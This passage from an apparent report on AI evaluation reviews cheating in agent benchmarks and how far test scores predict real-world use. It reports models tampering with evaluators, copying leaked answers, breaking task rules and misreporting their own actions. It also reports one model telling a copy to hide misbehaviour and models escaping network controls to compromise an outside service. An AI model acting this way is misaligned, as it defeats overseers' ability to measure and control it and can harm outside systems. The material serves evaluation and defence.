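*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination by how much a search reveals. At the lowest level, the search returns a web address that names the benchmark or identifies the question. At the middle level, the agent retrieves the question's wording or specific context without the answer, which can still narrow the search considerably. At the highest level, the page contains both the question and the answer, so the agent can simply copy it. One run can include all three levels, so reviewers need to check every step of a search.

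Looking things up is often what users want. Someone who asks an assistant to fix a bug would be glad to learn that the project has already fixed it. SWE-bench Verified, however, uses old bugs to stand in for bugs that nobody has fixed yet, which would have no existing fix for the agent to copy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) therefore asks whether the information would be available in the real setting that the test imitates. By this standard, the same look-up can be fair in a test of web research and unfair in a test of programming.

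### What CAISI found in its logs

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the logs of evaluations that CAISI had already run for other purposes. CAISI had too many logs for people to read them all, so language models read them first. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Staff write a rubric for each benchmark that lists the known ways to cheat, with examples of what to flag and what to leave alone.
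2. A reviewer model receives the rubric, the transcript, the original score and the intended solution.
3. It lists any violations, with the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10.
4. The system combines the verdicts of three different reviewer models. The published results include only detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

Reviewer confidences of 8, 6 and 2 count as a detection because they average 5.3, but confidences of 9, 3 and 2 do not, because they average 4.7, even though one reviewer was nearly certain. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating. This process makes false accusations unlikely but can still miss cases, so CAISI calls its figures lower bounds.

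| Benchmark | Tasks | What the models did | Successful cases | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 40 | Found solutions or walkthroughs online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Read a later version of the code | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Passed the tests without a real fix | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | 15 | Caused the required effect without using the specified vulnerability | Several models | 4.8% |

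The percentages look small partly because they pool all the models. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI names five models that each attempted 498 tasks once, for a total of 2,490 runs. The five cases for o4-mini are 0.2% of all runs but 1.0% of its own, so they could have raised its score by one percentage point without changing the other models' scores. We can't calculate this for GPT-5 on Cybench because the number of attempts per task varied between models.

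On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks. This suggests that the problem comes from those tasks more than from any one model, and that repairing them should remove most of it. The benchmark's developers have since released a version that closes several loopholes.

Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer from clues in the prompt, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the benchmark restores the original tests before scoring.

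### How often models break the rules

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers tests in which a model must find a hidden string by breaking into simulated computer systems. These tests require hacking, but only within a set scope. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model tried to go outside that scope or do something the rules prohibited, even if the attempt failed. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

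All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. It gives the number of runs only for GPT-5.4, but the other rates are also consistent with 475 runs per model.

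If the runs were independent, the 6.3-point gap between the highest and lowest rates would be about three standard errors, more than chance would easily produce. The 1.5-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily arise by chance. These rates are lower bounds because AISI used an automated monitor that may have missed cases.

AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and thinks that a model's training matters more. But CAISI's *Background* describes an experiment in which more capable models generally cheated more. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that models could pass only by cheating. Five models from two companies are too few to settle the question.

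Attempts to cheat don't necessarily inflate scores. AISI says its staff manually review transcripts for all of its published capability evaluations. It also says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected the results, though reviewers could have missed some.

Asking the models whether they had cheated was a poor substitute for this review. They did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described those attempts as wrong less than half of the time. They often described a prohibited action as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be because they misunderstood the rules.

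A model's written reasoning was no more dependable. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cheating cases, because it adjusts how much it writes for each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a violation in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Such a passage is useful evidence for a reviewer, but its absence does little to show that the model didn't cheat.

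AISI's rates do not carry over to other tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built to measure how often models take shortcuts. Such rates depend on how many shortcuts the tasks offer and what the evaluators count as cheating. CAISI counts any solution that defeats the purpose of the test, even if no rule forbids it. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt to cheat only when the agent's own commands show its purpose.

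### Keeping the grader out of reach

An agent that builds a machine-learning model often works in the same folder as the program that will score the result. If the agent can edit that program, it can report any score. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how often agents do this and how much overhead it takes to prevent it.

In one experiment, two small language models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, worked on improving programs for credit scoring, image recognition and sentiment analysis. Their instructions were to get a better score, with no mention of tampering. When the models could edit the evaluator that scored their programs, they did so in half of the runs, and the reported scores tended to exceed the true ones. When the researchers instead computed the official score with an untouched copy of the evaluator, kept outside the model's folder, none of the official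 scores was tampered with.

Locking the evaluator increased the median runtime by about 25–31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, locking the evaluator and blocking access to the test data together added only about 2%. The researchers attribute the difference to the repeated evaluations and extra checks that active agents trigger. Testers therefore can't use these control runs to estimate the slowdown for active agents.

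Locking the evaluator does not protect the test data. When the researchers ran scripted attacks, locking the evaluator stopped the tampering but left the data readable, while blocking access to the data protected it but did not stop the tampering. Only using both measures stopped both attacks. The logs contain no case of an agent reading the test data of its own accord, but the logging could miss files that an agent opened through a separate process.

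The finding of tampering in half of the runs deserves less weight than the effect of the lock. The rate was the same for both models, and each of the two agent designs accounted for half of the runs, so one design may have edited the evaluator every time and the other never. Both models were also small and old by 2026 standards. The lock's protection doesn't depend on the model or agent design, because the official score comes from code that the agent can't edit unless it escapes its environment.

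A grader that the agent can't tamper with may still accept a bad solution. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests hidden tests with different input values, which can catch a program that just returns the expected answers. Evaluators have to write these tests carefully, or the tests will reject correct solutions, as some in SWE-bench Verified did.

### Cleaning files and restricting the network

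Evaluators sometimes leave the answer in the test environment by accident. Coding benchmarks often include a copy of a real project with its version history, and that history may contain the later fix. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution in a configuration file.

Poolside found that all four agent benchmarks it reported for its Laguna models were open to cheating through leaked version histories or web searches (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, 2026). The company removed the leaked histories, offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers and calculated all its scores on the cleaned versions. It also searched its own runs for remaining shortcuts and found nothing significant, which is reassuring, though no one has independently confirmed it.

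Cleaning a test takes work because somebody has to find each leak first. It also makes scores harder to compare over time. A model that scores 60% on the cleaned version may be better than one that scored 65% on the leaky version, and the only way to find out is to rerun the older model on the cleaned version.

Restricting the network stops agents from searching for answers. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline, but in cybersecurity evaluations it lets agents install software packages and visit a list of approved sites. It kept some access because its logs showed that agents mostly used the internet to install software, and that in cybersecurity tasks they also read documentation and consulted a public database of factorised numbers. Real attackers have all of these resources, so an offline test may underestimate the danger from a model.

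An agent that does research on the web can't work offline, so *Glasseek* recommends blocking particular domains and limiting which files the agent can open. CAISI reports that performance fell by about 15% when the testing company Scale AI blocked one site, Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. But a list of blocked sites needs regular updates because people copy benchmarks to new places.

### Telling the model the rules

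CAISI's own instructions were part of the problem. It hadn't told models not to look for Cybench solutions online. Its rules for CVE-Bench were too strict, because they limited models to the information and files provided. This ruled out downloading the target software's source code, which a human researcher would do and CAISI considers fair.

The new instructions allow a model to download and inspect the source code but not to look up analyses of the vulnerability or ready-made attacks. Under these instructions, the attempt counts as a failure if the model causes the required effect in any other way.

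Clear rules take almost no effort to add. CAISI found that they also reduced false alarms in its transcript reviews, presumably because the reviewer models had clearer criteria to apply. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help.

AISI's results show that rules alone are not enough. An unenforced rule can even make a comparison less fair, because a model that follows it will score below an equally able model that ignores it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, thinks the wording of the prompt also affects how often models cheat, so two evaluators with different prompts could find different rates for the same model.

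### Reviewing transcripts and keeping independent records

Automated review saves labour even when it makes many mistakes. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and that a reviewer model flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest runs. People then need to read 585 transcripts instead of 10,000, of which 90 are from cheating runs and 495 from honest ones. Because only about 15% of the flagged runs involve cheating, marking them all as failures would penalise many more honest runs than cheating ones. The reviewer also misses ten cheating runs, which people won't find if they read only the flagged transcripts.

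CAISI deliberately started with reviewers that flagged too much, then refined the rubric by studying false alarms and cases where the reviewers disagreed. Giving reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable, but it also puts the answer key in another system. CAISI therefore suggests that benchmark developers might share solution files only on request.

Some benchmarks make review part of the scoring. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives two examples. PaperBench uses a judge that searches an agent's logs for forbidden web addresses and marks suspicious runs for review. In PostTrainBench, a language model checks the agents' code and data. It raised 23 flags for misuse of test data across five agents.

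Reviewers also need records that the agent cannot alter. Software outside the agent's environment should log the commands the agent runs, the files it opens and the network connections it makes. Atinafu and Cohen could identify tampering with confidence because they had a log of every edit and an untouched copy of the evaluator. Another reason not to rely on a model's own account is that the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included a model trying to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

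Complete records take up space, and people or models have to read them. The records can also expose private questions. Published transcripts contain worked answers, so evaluators should include canary strings in them.

### The environment needs real security

In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt caused no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems. Evaluators should therefore check that each task is possible before giving it to a capable agent.

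Evaluators also have to protect other people's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* reports that in July 2026, models in its internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

After reviewers find the runs in which a model cheated, they must decide how to score them. METR faced this decision in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. With METR's standard agent software, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had tested.

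| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon of leading models had been doubling every four months. At that pace, the choice of scoring method changed the result by the equivalent of up to about 18 months of progress.

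In an invented example, a model attempts 20 long tasks. It solves six properly, fails six and cheats successfully on eight. Its success rate is 30% (6/20) if the cheated tasks count as failures, 50% (6/12) if they are left out and 70% (14/20) if they count as successes.

Scoring the runs as failures measures how often the model completes a task within the rules. This suits a customer who needs work done properly, but it can underestimate ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. In a test for dangerous capabilities, that underestimate could make the model seem safer than it is.

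Leaving the runs out works well only if the remaining tasks are representative. They probably aren't if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve otherwise. METR also lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way, which helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Scoring runs that used a loophole as successes measures how often the model can pass by any means in this particular environment. Real work may not offer the same loopholes, and a customer would not accept most of the results.

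The best solution would be to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. If there isn't time, an evaluator should report the whole range. METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in the capabilities of earlier models. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own tests of this model contributed little to it.

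METR has since changed its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evidence in November, and Newsroom America reports that the tasks now include much longer and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should help measure horizons beyond the old set's range. Evaluators will still have to work out which runs solved the tasks properly, and that gets harder as the transcripts grow.

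### What a report should disclose

Someone who sees only "11.3 hours" has no way of knowing that a different scoring rule gives 270. A report on an agent evaluation should therefore include:

- what the agent could reach, including websites, files and tools
- the exact rules in its instructions
- what the evaluators counted as cheating, how they looked for it, and what share of the runs people checked
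- the number of attempts and of successes, for each model and benchmark
- the score under each reasonable way of treating the affected runs.

Evaluators often leave out even the first item. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and it learned that others ran it without access only by reading their published transcripts. Published transcripts also let outsiders work out how much the leaked version histories had affected the benchmark's leaderboard. An evaluator with a private test can publish transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest hidden.

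*OWE-Bench* is a good example of disclosure. Language models read every run, and people checked each counted violation against the commands, the instructions and the grader. The released data list every deliberate attempt in the audited runs, with its score. They also list eleven borderline cases that the researchers did not count, such as an agent that briefly edited a local build script, so readers who define a violation differently can do their own count.

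Outsiders can check a score more thoroughly if they also have the grading code. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes verifying recorded scores using the saved transcript, the grading code and repeated runs. This can expose a recorded pass that the benchmark's own grader does not reproduce. It can also catch an agent that did the work but reported it falsely, which a check for cheating alone would miss.

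Readers should also know who could change the report. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the two organizations had an informal understanding that the review was for confidential information, and that the review didn't change the post's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

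## Do test scores predict results with real users and real work?

If a model never trained on a test and solved the tasks within the rules, its score is a sound record of how it did on the test. The score predicts how the released product will do only if the company releases the system that evaluators tested and users get similar results from it.

### The system tested and the system in use

Any part of an AI system can change between testing and deployment. The developer may train the model further, or a customer may run it in a different scaffold. Businesses also write their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. If a pharmacy tells its chatbot to keep answers under 50 words, the chatbot may leave out a warning that the same model gave in a longer answer during the test.

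Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the scores in Epoch's chart run from about 55% to 72%. A customer who picks a model for its 5-point lead on a leaderboard therefore can't assume that it will still lead in their own scaffold.

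Prompt wording mattered less, at least for multiple-choice questions. Epoch tried several prompts and temperatures with the open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got average scores between 74% and 80%. Scores varied about as much across repeated runs with the same set-up.

The company that hosts the model made a bigger difference. Anyone with enough hardware can host an open model. Epoch ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same, and every model's scores differed between hosts. Some hosts returned empty replies or cut them off early, and others rejected requests because of traffic limits. In one case, the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason never reached Amazon's hosting service, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

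Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, which it doesn't do for the scores it normally publishes. The comparison therefore mixes the quality of the answers with the reliability of the service. Customers care about both, but measuring what the model can do requires removing the failed requests first. Hosts also had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. This is a problem for evaluators, who want to test a model as soon as it comes out, when its hosts have had the least time to fix their errors.

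Even the interface between the test software and the model can affect scores. On tau-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated user, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one that most test software uses. This self-reported figure is far larger than the 3 points OpenAI reported for a similar change on SWE-bench Verified.

Epoch AI warns in the notes to its benchmark data that its scores describe performance under its own test conditions and may not hold elsewhere. A customer can check this by running a few hundred of its own tasks through the scaffold and host it plans to use, which costs much less than discovering a problem after the purchase.

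### Testing with and without safeguards

Safeguards are another part of the system that can differ, and evaluators should test dangerous capabilities both with and without them. Testing with safeguards shows what an ordinary user can get from the product, but evaluators may mistake a blocked answer for a lack of knowledge. Testing without them shows what is available to someone who gets past them or removes them from an open model, but it overstates what most users can do.

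Suppose a model without safeguards succeeds at 60% of a set of harmful tasks, and a filter blocks 95% of such requests. A single request then succeeds 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.6). But if an attacker tries 20 phrasings of the request, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the filter, at least one passes 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the attacker succeeds at about 38% of the tasks.

Real attempts aren't independent. A good filter may detect the topic and block all 20, while an attacker who finds one wording that works can reuse it. A test with safeguards therefore has to include people trying hard to defeat them. Results from testing without safeguards also stay useful for longer, because a company can change a filter in an afternoon without changing the model's capabilities.

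### People asking chatbots about symptoms

The best evidence on how much users affect the result comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the same models on the same medical scenarios, both alone and with members of the public using them.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. Each group gave 600 answers.

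| Model | Alone: correct action | Alone: names a relevant condition | With a participant: mentions a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

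Information about conditions was lost at two stages. On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they read the doctors' full description. When a participant described the problem instead, the rate fell 26 points to 68.6%. It fell at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

To explain the first loss, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the models correctly sent one to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

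The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants had to pick the right ones without medical training, and 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct, barely better than the models' suggestions. It would therefore be unfair to blame the second loss on people ignoring good advice.

Two tests without human participants failed to reveal the problem. For the first, Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions, while participants using it scored below 20% in the study. The second test replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did.

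The simulations were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. Each extra 10 points of accuracy among simulated patients corresponded to only 2 to 3 more among real ones for the course of action, and roughly none for conditions. Perfect prediction would have given 10. These estimates are rough because each model had ten scenarios. The finding that simulated patients did too well is more reliable, and is a reason to be careful with any benchmark that uses a model in place of the user, as tau-bench does.

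The participants were role-playing, so they were not ill or frightened and had to describe symptoms they had only read about. The models are also old, because the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but doubt that higher scores will necessarily help real users.

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested how models handle incomplete information from patients. It used 500 cases reconstructed from medical dialogues and similar sources, and checked whether a model chose the right one of four next steps as the patient revealed more. Adding a short instruction prompt improved 10 of 11 models. But when the right step was to ask for more information, the prompted models did so only 33.5% of the time. No patients took part and another model classified the replies, so the benchmark can't show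 how people would fare. It does suggest that many models still give advice too early, when a question might have brought out the missing symptom.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leading models outperform experts on written tests about laboratory protocols and how to fix failed experiments. Governments and developers worry that such models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models help beginners do physical laboratory work.

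The study included 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Seventy-six of them, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model. The models, which included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the last weeks.

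The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate to about a quarter to models more than doubling it.

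The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore far too imprecise to show that AI didn't help novices.

The smaller steps are more informative. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI access makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the low completion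 rates, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. Still, it makes a very large average benefit unlikely for these models and these users.

Several things may have kept the benefit small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and beginners have trouble spotting such errors. Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

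We can't tell from the trial how much each of these contributed. Bean and colleagues could measure the effect of the user because they also gave the models the same scenarios directly. Hong and colleagues had no such comparison because a language model can't physically do laboratory work. Comparing their results with written benchmarks wouldn't isolate the effect of the user either, because the tasks also differ.

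The results could overstate or understate the real danger. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, all of which made it easier than a real project. But the participants had only four hours of training in using language models and lacked the specialised biology tools that have appeared since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

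### Code that passes the tests but fails review

In software, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) isolates the effect of the grader by comparing human and automatic judgments of the same code. Four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into an open-source project) reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified and said whether they would accept each one. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The fixes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

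Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also showed them 47 of the original human fixes, without saying whether a person or a model had written each fix. They accepted 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had accepted all of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept a model's fixes for 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic grader. The models' average score was 24 points lower with maintainers as judges than with the grader (standard error 2.7). Some fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other parts of the code or didn't solve the reported problem. Poor style is a less serious problem than a fix that doesn't work, but both require more work before the project can use the code.

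METR assumed that maintainers would also reject every fix that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit found many tests in the same benchmark that reject correct solutions, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. But when maintainers reviewed the 31 failed fixes, which covered 27 tasks, they found a wrongly rejected fix for only one task, and correcting for this hardly changed the result. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model did not solve consistently.

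The study covers 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects and 95 of its 500 tasks, and the maintainers did not have their usual automatic checks. METR also found that the models' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when maintainers judged the work, but calls this weak evidence. When METR included only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

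### Developers working with AI

Most programmers use AI as an assistant, so its effect on their work matters more to an employer than whether an agent can finish a task alone. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was the change in average time:

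*S* = (time with AI allowed)/(time without AI) − 1

If a task takes 60 minutes without AI and 45 with it, *S* is −25%. The developers expected −24% before they started. The result was +19%, so they took longer when they could use AI. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

These developers knew large, mature projects extremely well, which left an assistant less to contribute. The researchers say the result doesn't apply to all programming or to later models, and newer data support this caution. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers from the first trial, the estimate was now −18%, with a confidence interval from −38% to +9%. For the 47 new developers, it was −4% (from −15% to +9%).

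Some developers refused to take part in the second experiment because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. This problem gets worse as AI improves. Suppose a developer has nine one-hour tasks on which AI saves nothing, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand but 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 29 hours to 11, a saving of 62%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

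METR therefore thinks the true savings were probably larger than its estimates, but it calls the data very weak evidence of their size. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people. Some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

Other methods avoid these problems but have other weaknesses. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR employees and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. These estimates cover only tasks that the employees chose to give to an agent, and they rely on the model's guesses about the time needed without AI.

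People also do different work when AI makes it faster. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, and that they would never have built otherwise. Counting those days as time saved may overstate the benefit, so METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked.

Such surveys still depend on people judging their own gains, which the developers in the first trial did badly. The same problem came up in METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff said the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and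 individual gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR relied more on the company's benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to check, so METR acknowledges that the scores could overstate the real improvement. Outsiders can't determine whether they do, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

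Counting finished products is another way to avoid self-reports. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes research from MIT and the Wharton School on more than 100,000 developers who use the code-sharing site GitHub. When developers used agents that write code alongside them, lines of code rose by 741% and proposed changes by 65%, but software releases rose by only 20%. The researchers blame human bottlenecks later in the process. The experiences of METR's maintainers suggest what such a bottleneck looks like, since someone has to read all that code and send much of it back.

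### What better models would change

The models in these studies are at least a year old, so it matters which gaps a better model would close. Some gaps come from the model's errors, such as the wrong DNA sequences in the laboratory trial, and those should shrink as models improve. Code quality was already improving within METR's sample. Most of the progress between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in writing code that maintainers would accept.

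For the returning developers, the estimate moved from +19% to −18% in about a year. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the 37-point change is about 2.4 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and the absence of some people and tasks from the second experiment probably made AI look less useful than it was. It is therefore reasonable to believe the improvement is real, but its size is quite uncertain.

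When users leave out information, more medical knowledge doesn't help, but a model that asks better questions might. Developers can train models to ask them, but will need tests with real people to find out whether the training worked. A narrow grader is a flaw in the test itself. A better model may well pass more of the tests, but they still won't measure code style.

Unrepresentative tasks are the hardest problem to fix. Evaluators prefer tasks that software can score, but a lot of valuable work can't be scored that way. As models approach full marks on the tasks software can score, those scores become less informative about how well the models do other work.

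### When tests understate what a model can do

In all of these studies, people got less from a model than its test scores suggested, but scores can also understate a model's real ability. This is called under-elicitation, and it results from poor tools, bad prompts and small computing budgets. Many of the faults Epoch found also lower scores. If a host cuts off 10% of a model's replies, and the model would have got 80% of those right, its score drops by 8 points although the model is no worse.

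Customers who see such a score may buy a product that differs from the one tested. The consequences are more serious in a test for dangerous capabilities. Suppose the developer that promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 60% has a model that scores 55% in the evaluator's scaffold. If a better scaffold added 15 points, the difference Epoch measured between scaffolds for Kimi K2 Thinking, an attacker using it could reach 70%.

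Epoch recommends different scaffolds for different purposes. To compare models, one simple standard scaffold is usually enough. To find out what the best models can do, evaluators need the leading products, which are harder to reproduce and may suit one model better than another. Safety evaluators mostly want to know what the best models can do, so they should try several scaffolds and take the highest result seriously.

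Reporting only the highest of several scores overstates performance, because the highest score is partly luck. This happened with companies that tested many variants on Chatbot Arena. Evaluators can avoid it by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another. They should also report how much effort they put into elicitation, because a low score after an afternoon of work is much weaker evidence of safety than the same score after a month of work.

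METR's comparison with maintainers may also understate what the agents could do. The agents had one attempt, while a human developer normally gets comments and revises. If maintainers first reject half of an agent's fixes, and the agent repairs half of those after one round of comments, the project ends up with 75% of the original fixes. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems its maintainers found, and says it has not shown a basic limit on what agents can do.

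This explanation is plausible, but METR didn't test it, and without a test it could excuse almost any disappointing result. To test whether better prompts would have satisfied the maintainers, someone could write those prompts, run the agents again and ask the maintainers to review the new code. Evaluators should be equally reluctant to assume that a dangerous-capability score is the most a model can achieve, because users will keep building tools around the model after its release, and it may also perform below its ability when it detects a test.

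## Does a model behave differently when it recognises a test?

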